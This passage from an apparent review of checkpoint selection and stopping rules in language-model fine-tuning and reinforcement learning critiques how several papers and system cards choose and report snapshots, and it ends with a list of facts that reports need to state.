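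They conclude that selection by loss is sound within a recipe. This is fair for the strongest correlation, −0.88, but −0.38 is weak. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the one with the lower loss would be the better of two candidates about 63 percent of the time at −0.38, compared with 85 percent at −0.88.

Their data also suit the loss unusually well. For every training example, an evaluator graded a draft answer and a model revised it until it passed the customer's own test. The resulting answers are therefore consistent and meet the standard the judge later uses to score the model, so giving them a high probability is closer to doing the task well than it would be with mixed data from many writers.

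The length of training matters even more. Their main sweep trained for a single epoch, and in 658 of 682 LoRA runs the loss ended close to its lowest value. All 24 exceptions used the highest learning rate. In most of these runs, the loss rule and the final checkpoint would therefore have given nearly the same model. The two choices differ in runs of several epochs, where the loss starts to rise while the answers may still be improving.

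O'Neill and colleagues did not see the late improvement that Kaur and colleagues found. When O'Neill and colleagues trained for longer, the loss began to rise after about two epochs, judged quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Stopping near the lowest loss would have been a good decision for the tasks they studied. Adding more examples lowered the loss but did not make a third epoch worthwhile.

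The loss of general instruction-following is relevant to the maths results too. Chang and colleagues scored only the skills they were training, so a checkpoint that ties with the others on GSM8K could still have lost the most ability on other tasks. Comparing every choice with the final checkpoint, as they advise, is a good way to measure accuracy, but it doesn't show that the final checkpoint is safe.

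A second possible piece of contrary evidence is a study of small classifiers by Apicella and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues cite as favouring loss-based validation. The current version, which has a new subtitle, no longer supports a general preference for the loss. The loss had an advantage mainly in some settings where the criterion was also used to decide when to stop training.

The halting rule in those experiments put accuracy at a disadvantage as a stopping metric. The small networks could train for up to 20,000 epochs, but the rule stopped training after 20 epochs without a strict improvement. The smallest dataset left about 135 validation examples, so accuracy on it could only change in steps of 0.7 percentage points. A developer who wants to halt on accuracy should therefore set a much longer patience than for loss, or let the run finish.

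### Why the last checkpoint does well in supervised fine-tuning

Part of the final checkpoint's strength comes from the learning-rate schedule. Chang and colleagues raised the learning rate for the first 5 percent of the steps and then lowered it linearly to zero. With this schedule, the last tenth of the steps contributes about 1 percent of the learning rate summed over the run. The parameters therefore barely move at the end, and the random effects of individual batches have had time to settle. Earlier checkpoints were saved while the parameters were still changing quickly.

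O'Neill and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with one that fell along a cosine curve, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the learning rate they recommend, the falling schedule reached a lower loss in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.045 nats. At three times that rate, the constant runs finished 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their own best checkpoints. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would undo that increase, but it would help much less in a well-tuned run with a falling rate. This comparison used validation loss, so the effect on the quality of answers could be smaller.

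Comparing checkpoints within one run shows which one to keep, but it is weaker evidence about how long the next run should be, because the scores also depend on the learning rate schedule. Suppose a 250-step run scores slightly lower at step 150 than at the end. At step 150 the learning rate is still about 40 percent of its peak. A run planned for 150 steps would have lowered it to zero by then and could well have produced a better model than the saved checkpoint, so the lower score doesn't establish that 150 steps are too few.

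### Reinforcement learning runs where the final checkpoint seldom won

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* at first appears to contradict these findings, because it reports that the final checkpoint was best in only 7 of 36 cases. The researchers trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, with three seeds each. Every run had 1,000 steps and ten checkpoints. The 36 cases come from testing the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks for each combination of model and training set.

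Their own rule did best in 20 of the cases. At each checkpoint, it ranks the questions from the preceding 100 training steps by how uncertain the model was, judged by the probabilities of its answers, and averages the rewards on the most uncertain few percent. The idea is that a model that earns rewards on questions it finds hard is more likely to do well on new ones. The other rules used the average training reward, the reward on held-out questions, the highest-reward questions, or the final checkpoint.

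Counting wins makes the final checkpoint look worse than it was. With five equally good rules and no ties, each would win about 7 of 36 cases by chance. Average differences are more informative, and the paper's results allow a reader to calculate them:

| Benchmark | Uncertainty rule minus final checkpoint (points) | Held-out reward minus final checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
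| Minerva Math | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| all four | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Choosing a checkpoint by held-out reward is the nearest equivalent to Chang and colleagues' accuracy rule, and it also failed to beat the final checkpoint.

The uncertainty rule did better, beating the final checkpoint by 1.2 points on average, but almost all of that gain came from two benchmarks. MATH-500 was not an independent test, because the researchers tried several values for the share of hard questions and kept the one with the highest MATH-500 accuracy for each model and training set. This gave their rule an advantage over the final checkpoint on that benchmark.

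AMC 2023 is very small. The paper lists its size as 50 problems, but the scores move in steps that fit 40, so the gain of 2.8 points is about one extra problem solved. The rule was ahead in eight of the nine combinations on this benchmark, which suggests that the gain isn't all luck. But every model answered the same few problems, and one or two that happen to favour the rule would be enough to produce that lead. On the other two benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 0.6, which is close to the result for supervised fine-tuning.

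The two studies also treat noise differently. Chang and colleagues paired the scores within each run and calculated intervals over configurations. The reinforcement learning study compares averages over three seeds and counts two rules as tied only when their averages differ by less than half a standard deviation. If the seeds were independent, two equally good rules would differ by at least that much in more than half of comparisons, so many of the 36 wins are no better than ties.

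Selection might still help more in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data, so an unlucky update can affect the next batch, and the performance of small models can vary considerably between neighbouring checkpoints. The study's results are compatible with a real gain from the uncertainty rule in such unstable runs. They do not show that the final checkpoint is generally a bad choice, and they don't contradict the finding that ordinary validation rarely improves on it. A direct test would fix the share of hard questions in advance and use several hundred new problems.

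### The random seed can matter more than the checkpoint

The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. In the reinforcement learning study, the standard deviation of the final checkpoint's score across seeds was typically 0.9 points on MATH-500 and 4.3 points on AMC 2023. The largest on MATH-500 was 4.0 points, for a Falcon model trained on one of the datasets.

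These estimates are rough, since each comes from only three runs, but they suggest that checkpoint choice changes scores by less than two runs can differ by chance. If two training methods are equally good and a researcher runs each once, a standard deviation of 0.9 points per run means that the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That is more than the accuracy rule gained over the final checkpoint in any of Chang and colleagues' analyses, and more than it gained over the loss rule.

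The two sources of luck can also add up. Suppose a researcher trains a model with five different seeds, saves ten checkpoints from each run and reports the highest of the 50 scores. That score benefits from a lucky seed and from a checkpoint that happens to suit the test questions. Testing the selected model on new questions would remove the second advantage but not the first, because that model may really be better than the others. Another developer who runs the method once should expect the average score over seeds, with the same selection rule applied to each run, rather than the highest.

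### Stopping on the true labels

Apicella and colleagues measure each stopping rule by how far the test score of its chosen checkpoint falls below the highest test score anywhere in the run. They use that highest score only for this comparison, never to select a model. No validation rule could be expected to reach it, because the highest of thousands of noisy test scores is partly luck. The 0.97-point gap between the best and final checkpoints in the supervised runs overstates the available gain for the same reason.

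Using true labels to decide when to stop is more serious if the method is meant for situations where nobody has them. One example is weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than they are. Researchers hope the strong model will use what it already knows to do better than its supervisor, but with enough training it may learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

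In a hypothetical run, the weak supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would reach 90 percent if trained on true labels. Trained on the weak labels instead, the strong model reaches 78 percent at step 200 and falls to 72 percent by the end. A researcher who stops at step 200 can report that the method recovers 60 percent of the 30-point gap, compared with 40 percent at the final checkpoint.

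A developer would need the true labels to know that step 200 is the right place to stop. Agreement with the supervisor can keep rising after step 200, since copying its mistakes counts as agreement, so a validation set with weak labels would favour a later checkpoint. A separate test set with true labels would remove any luck from the reported 78 percent, but the result would still depend on information that the method is supposed to do without. The 78 percent is best read as an upper limit on what the method could achieve with a perfect stopping rule. A developer without true labels could obtain the 72 percent at the end of a fixed budget, provided that nobody used true labels to choose the budget either.

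## How papers and developers choose and report checkpoints

In 2022, researchers were already passing over the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained their supervised models for 16 passes through the data. Validation loss got worse after the first pass, but further passes raised both the reward model's score and people's ratings. They therefore selected the supervised model by its reward-model score on the validation set, using that score as a proxy for human ratings.

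In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model for 15 passes over 1,000 examples. They found that perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, did not track the quality of the answers, so they picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, using the answers to 50 development prompts. Nobody can exactly repeat a choice made by hand, and a win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. However, the development prompts were separate from the test prompts, so picking a checkpoint that did well on them by luck could not inflate the reported results.

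### Choosing on separate data

A recent protocol selects the checkpoint by a written rule instead of by hand. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand implied meaning, such as an indirect request to iron a shirt. The model writes its own questions and reference answers, learns from its own worked examples, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. An untuned copy of the model judges whether each answer matches the reference, and its verdict provides most of the reward.

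The training program saves a checkpoint at every step of reinforcement learning. With 3,000 questions, batches of 128 and four passes, there are at most about 94 candidates. To choose one, Park and colleagues generate up to 600 new questions, remove any that also appear in the training data, and keep the checkpoint with the most answers that the judge accepts. In a tie, they keep the later checkpoint.

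With so many candidates, the winning score on the 600 questions is probably too high. At an accuracy of 80 percent and a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, the highest-scoring of 94 equally good candidates would score about 1.8 points above its true accuracy. This does not inflate the published results, which come from four other benchmarks.

A different weakness of the rule is that the same judge supplied the reward and selects the checkpoint, so the selection score is the proxy reward on new questions. The score can show that a model has memorised its training questions, but not that it has learned to give wrong answers the judge rates highly. The judge agreed with people on 80 of 100 answers, so such errors are possible. Park and colleagues call the tie-break's choice of the later step more conservative because that step has absorbed more of the training signal, but a later checkpoint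 has usually also drifted further. The tie-break's advantage is that it leaves the researchers no discretion in choosing between tied checkpoints.

Checkpoint selection could have contributed little to the headline result, a 5.5-point gain for the 14-billion-parameter model on three accuracy benchmarks. Park and colleagues repeated the training three times, and the average gain was 4.9 points. Supervised training accounted for 4.3 of those points, and reinforcement learning, the stage with the selection rule, added 0.7.

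A shared validation set also matters for the baselines. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks by typing terminal commands. Their method, DepGPO, changes GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO rewards or penalises every step of an attempt equally, while DepGPO concentrates the reward or penalty on the commands that the final result depended on. Within each comparison, all methods started from the same supervised checkpoint and used the same fixed validation tasks.

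In their training curves for a 9-billion-parameter model, GRPO's reward rises at first and then falls. If every method keeps its best checkpoint on the validation tasks, GRPO is judged near its peak rather than after its decline. But good validation scores did not protect the baselines in every setting. These are pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on SETA, a collection of terminal tasks:

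| Model | Pass rate, 9 billion parameters (%) | Pass rate, 27 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| supervised starting point | 15.3 | 25.9 |
| GRPO | 11.1 | 25.1 |
| GiGPO, another step-level method | 11.2 | 16.6 |
| DepGPO | 25.2 | 37.8 |

Both baselines finished training with lower scores than the model they started from. A developer who counted the starting checkpoint as a candidate and tested it under realistic conditions would probably have kept it. One possible cause of the drop is that training on SETA allowed 10 interaction steps per attempt, while the benchmark allowed 56. A checkpoint that does well in short attempts may do badly in long ones.

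For the smaller model, DepGPO's lead is 14.2 points over GRPO but 10.0 over the starting point. The second figure is still a large improvement, and it is more useful to a developer who could choose not to train further. Li and colleagues report standard deviations, mostly between 0.1 and 3 points, from testing the trained models three times, so these don't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

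### Fixing the budget first

Fixing the number of passes removes the choice between checkpoints within a run, but researchers still have to choose the number. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used one pass per round of DPO and said this prevents overfitting, but they did not compare it with a shorter or longer run. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO runs peaked early, which shows that one pass isn't automatically safe.

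In their method, a reply that dissatisfied a user becomes the rejected answer, and a new reply from the current model becomes the preferred one. After training on these pairs, the model writes new preferred answers for the next round. The number of rounds is therefore a second stopping decision, and it can change which method looks better. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for 14-billion-parameter models trained on about 4,000 examples per round. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers in each pair.

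| Method | After round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| iterative DPO | 37.1 | 48.3 |

DRIFT leads iterative DPO by 11.6 points after the first round. Iterative DPO's final model leads DRIFT's by 1.5 points, and DRIFT leads by 0.4 if we compare each method's best round. The last two differences are smaller than the standard error of a single win rate on the benchmark's 805 prompts, which is about 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues' claim that DRIFT is better on every metric is therefore too strong, but they report both rounds for every method, so readers can make all three comparisons.

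Their summary is less informative because it reports only the highest gains, as "up to" figures. For each model size, they trained six DRIFT versions, using three datasets and two rounds. The highest AlpacaEval gains were 9.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on real user feedback, and 12.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, trained on a different dataset that GPT-4 had scored. The average gains over the six versions were 5.4 and 11.1 points. With the benchmark's correction for answer length, the two highest-scoring models gained only 3.0 and 3.9 points.

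A developer can also use earlier runs to choose how long to train. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer fine-tuned GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, to use software tools. Writer first did twelve development runs, varying the learning rate, the training data, the strength of a KL penalty and the number of passes through the data. It then chose one pass for the final run over a two-pass variant.

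A search thus set the budget before the final run. Du and colleagues give no scores for the twelve runs, so a reader can't tell whether two passes were clearly worse or nearly tied. The final run also used a newer base model and a different optimiser, either of which could change the best length. The candidate budgets may have differed little, though. One development run used a stricter filter that kept 240 examples, or 37 percent. If that was 37 percent of the main dataset, one pass covered about 650 examples in roughly 40 updates.

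### Choosing on the benchmarks that the paper reports

*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents from shorter examples, is a clear case of the problem of choosing on the test set. The researchers started with 6,196 recorded attempts to answer questions about images by searching the web. Many attempts contain searches whose results the agent never used, and one edit, pruning, deletes those searches. Other edits merge parallel searches into one step, and in some versions a language model then rewrites the merged reasoning so that it reads as a single passage.

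They selected each system's checkpoint by its average accuracy on four benchmarks, which they call held-out. The benchmark questions were not used for training, but they were used for selection, and the main results report the same averages that won the selection. They tested four checkpoints for the three edited versions whose selection scores they give, but only step 600 for the model trained on the original data.

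| Training step | Original data | Pruned | Strict merging, rewritten | Looser merging, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | not tested | 47.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 |
| 600 | 48.4 | **50.0** | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| 800 | not tested | 46.5 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
| 1,396 (final) | not tested | 45.1 | **48.1** | **47.6** |

(Average accuracy in percent. Bold marks the checkpoint that Chen and colleagues kept.)

The main accuracy claim is that the pruned version scores 1.7 points higher than the original. Each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, although testing both models on the same questions reduces the error of the difference. If the four pruned checkpoints were equally good and their errors correlated at 0.8, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by about 0.6 points. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because the checkpoints' scores differ by 4.9 points, which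 is more than chance alone would explain.

The missing baseline scores are a more serious problem. The main comparison uses both models at step 600, where the pruned model peaked. The baseline may have peaked at step 200 or 800, and a slightly higher score there would remove much of the 1.7-point lead. Chen and colleagues say they selected the baseline's checkpoint by the same rule as the others, but they had only one baseline checkpoint to choose from. At the final step, the pruned model is the worst of the three edited versions and scores 3.2 points below the baseline's step-600 score.

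A second baseline, in which a language model deletes steps it labels redundant, was also tested at one checkpoint. The pruned model beats it by 5.7 points. That lead is harder to attribute to checkpoint choice, but the pruned model's own score changed by nearly as much between training steps 600 and 1,396.

The choice of checkpoint affects the efficiency results too. The version with strict merging and rewriting uses 48 percent fewer tokens per question than the baseline, but it trained for more than twice as many steps, so some of the reduction could come from the longer training. The pruned model uses 30 percent fewer tokens than the baseline at the same step, which is the better estimate of what editing the data achieves at a given training length.

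Testing a checkpoint takes a lot of computation, which partly explains the design. Each test runs an agent on 1,101 questions, with up to 128 rounds of interaction per question. Chen and colleagues are also right that validation loss would have been a poor way to choose checkpoints for the two merged versions, whose accuracy was highest at the end even though the loss had been rising since step 600. Choosing checkpoints with a small separate set of questions would have avoided relying on either the loss or the reported benchmarks.

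### Which snapshot a system card describes

AI companies publish system cards that describe a new model and its safety tests. Testing often begins before training ends, so different results in one card can come from different snapshots, as the companies usually call checkpoints. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) lists six: an early version, two trained to be helpful without the usual safety training, two release candidates and the released model. Some did better on questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, others on hacking or acting autonomously. Anthropic used all six snapshots' scores when it assessed the model's dangerous capabilities.

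OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) reports results from two checkpoints. Outside experts tried to provoke harmful behaviour in a near-final version, which OpenAI also used for two persuasion tests with human participants. The remaining tests used the released version. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because later training had made only small improvements. Readers can question that judgement because the card identifies the version used in each test.

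Taking the highest score across snapshots is cautious when the test measures a dangerous capability. Suppose six snapshots can each truly complete 45 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer tests each on 100 tasks. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the highest score will average about 48 percent. If a score of 50 percent triggers extra safeguards, this upward bias makes the safeguards slightly more likely to apply. An unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model without one. An earlier snapshot may also show a skill that later safety training hides rather than removes.

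If the same tasks appeared in a table of the model's strengths, the extra 3 points would overstate the performance that users get. Taking the highest score on each benchmark from a different snapshot is worse, because no single model has that combination of scores. For refusals of harmful requests, the cautious choice is to report the lowest score. For dangerous capabilities, reporting the highest score accounts only for differences between snapshots, and that score can still be far too low if the testers gave the model weak tools or too little time.

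The instructions given to a model can affect its results as much as the choice of checkpoint. Du and colleagues tested Palmyra x6 on 500 harmful requests written by experts. It scored 67.0 for safety with the system message that Writer adds in deployment, compared with 58.4 for the base model. They attribute the 8.6-point difference to the message, but Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 without it, so the message added 11.6 points to a fine-tuned model that was otherwise 3.0 points less safe than the base. They call the scores of 55.4 and 58.4 nearly identical, which may be true, but they report no uncertainty interval for the difference. Although 67.0 is the relevant score for Writer's customers, 55.4 is the better measure of whether a single pass of fine-tuning preserved the base model's behaviour.

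Developers can also apply selection to a whole model. Suppose a developer cancels a release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is like applying a safety threshold once, to a single candidate, with the option of releasing nothing. If the developer instead kept revising the model until a version passed, the number of failed versions would be part of the evidence about the one it released.

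### What a report has to state

A reader needs six facts to judge a result that depends on a stopping rule. The first is the rule itself, including how it handles ties and whether it can select the starting model. The second is when the researchers settled on the rule. A rule written after the test scores were known may be sensible, but those scores can't be used to test it.

A report should state both the number of candidate checkpoints and the data used to select among them, so that readers can use the formula for same-item optimism to estimate how much of the winning score is due to luck. It has to give the number of candidates for every method, including the baselines. That number includes checkpoints from development runs if the researchers used their scores to set the length of the final run.

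The final checkpoint's score shows what a fixed budget would have achieved, so comparing it with the selected checkpoint's score shows how much the stopping rule changed the result. The report should also state the number of random seeds, so that readers know whether the score describes a method or one run. If there are several seeds, it should give the average and the spread, as Park and colleagues did for one of their models.

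The table applies the list to two of the papers.

| What to state | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | most correct answers according to the judge, later step if tied | highest average accuracy on four benchmarks |
| When fixed | judge's threshold before the benchmark tests, no date for the rule | no date |
| Candidates | every step, total not given | four for the edited versions shown, one for each baseline |
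| Selection data | up to 600 new questions, separate from the benchmarks | the benchmarks in the main results |
| Final-checkpoint score | not given | given for three edited versions, not for the baselines |
| Seeds | three runs of one model, one of each other | no repeated runs |

Park and colleagues could fill their largest gap by evaluating the last checkpoint of each run on the four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues would need about 3,300 more agent runs to test their main baseline at the other three steps. Without any new runs, Chen and colleagues could also remove the upward bias that comes from selecting and scoring the pruned model on the same questions, by splitting the questions in half as Chang and colleagues did.
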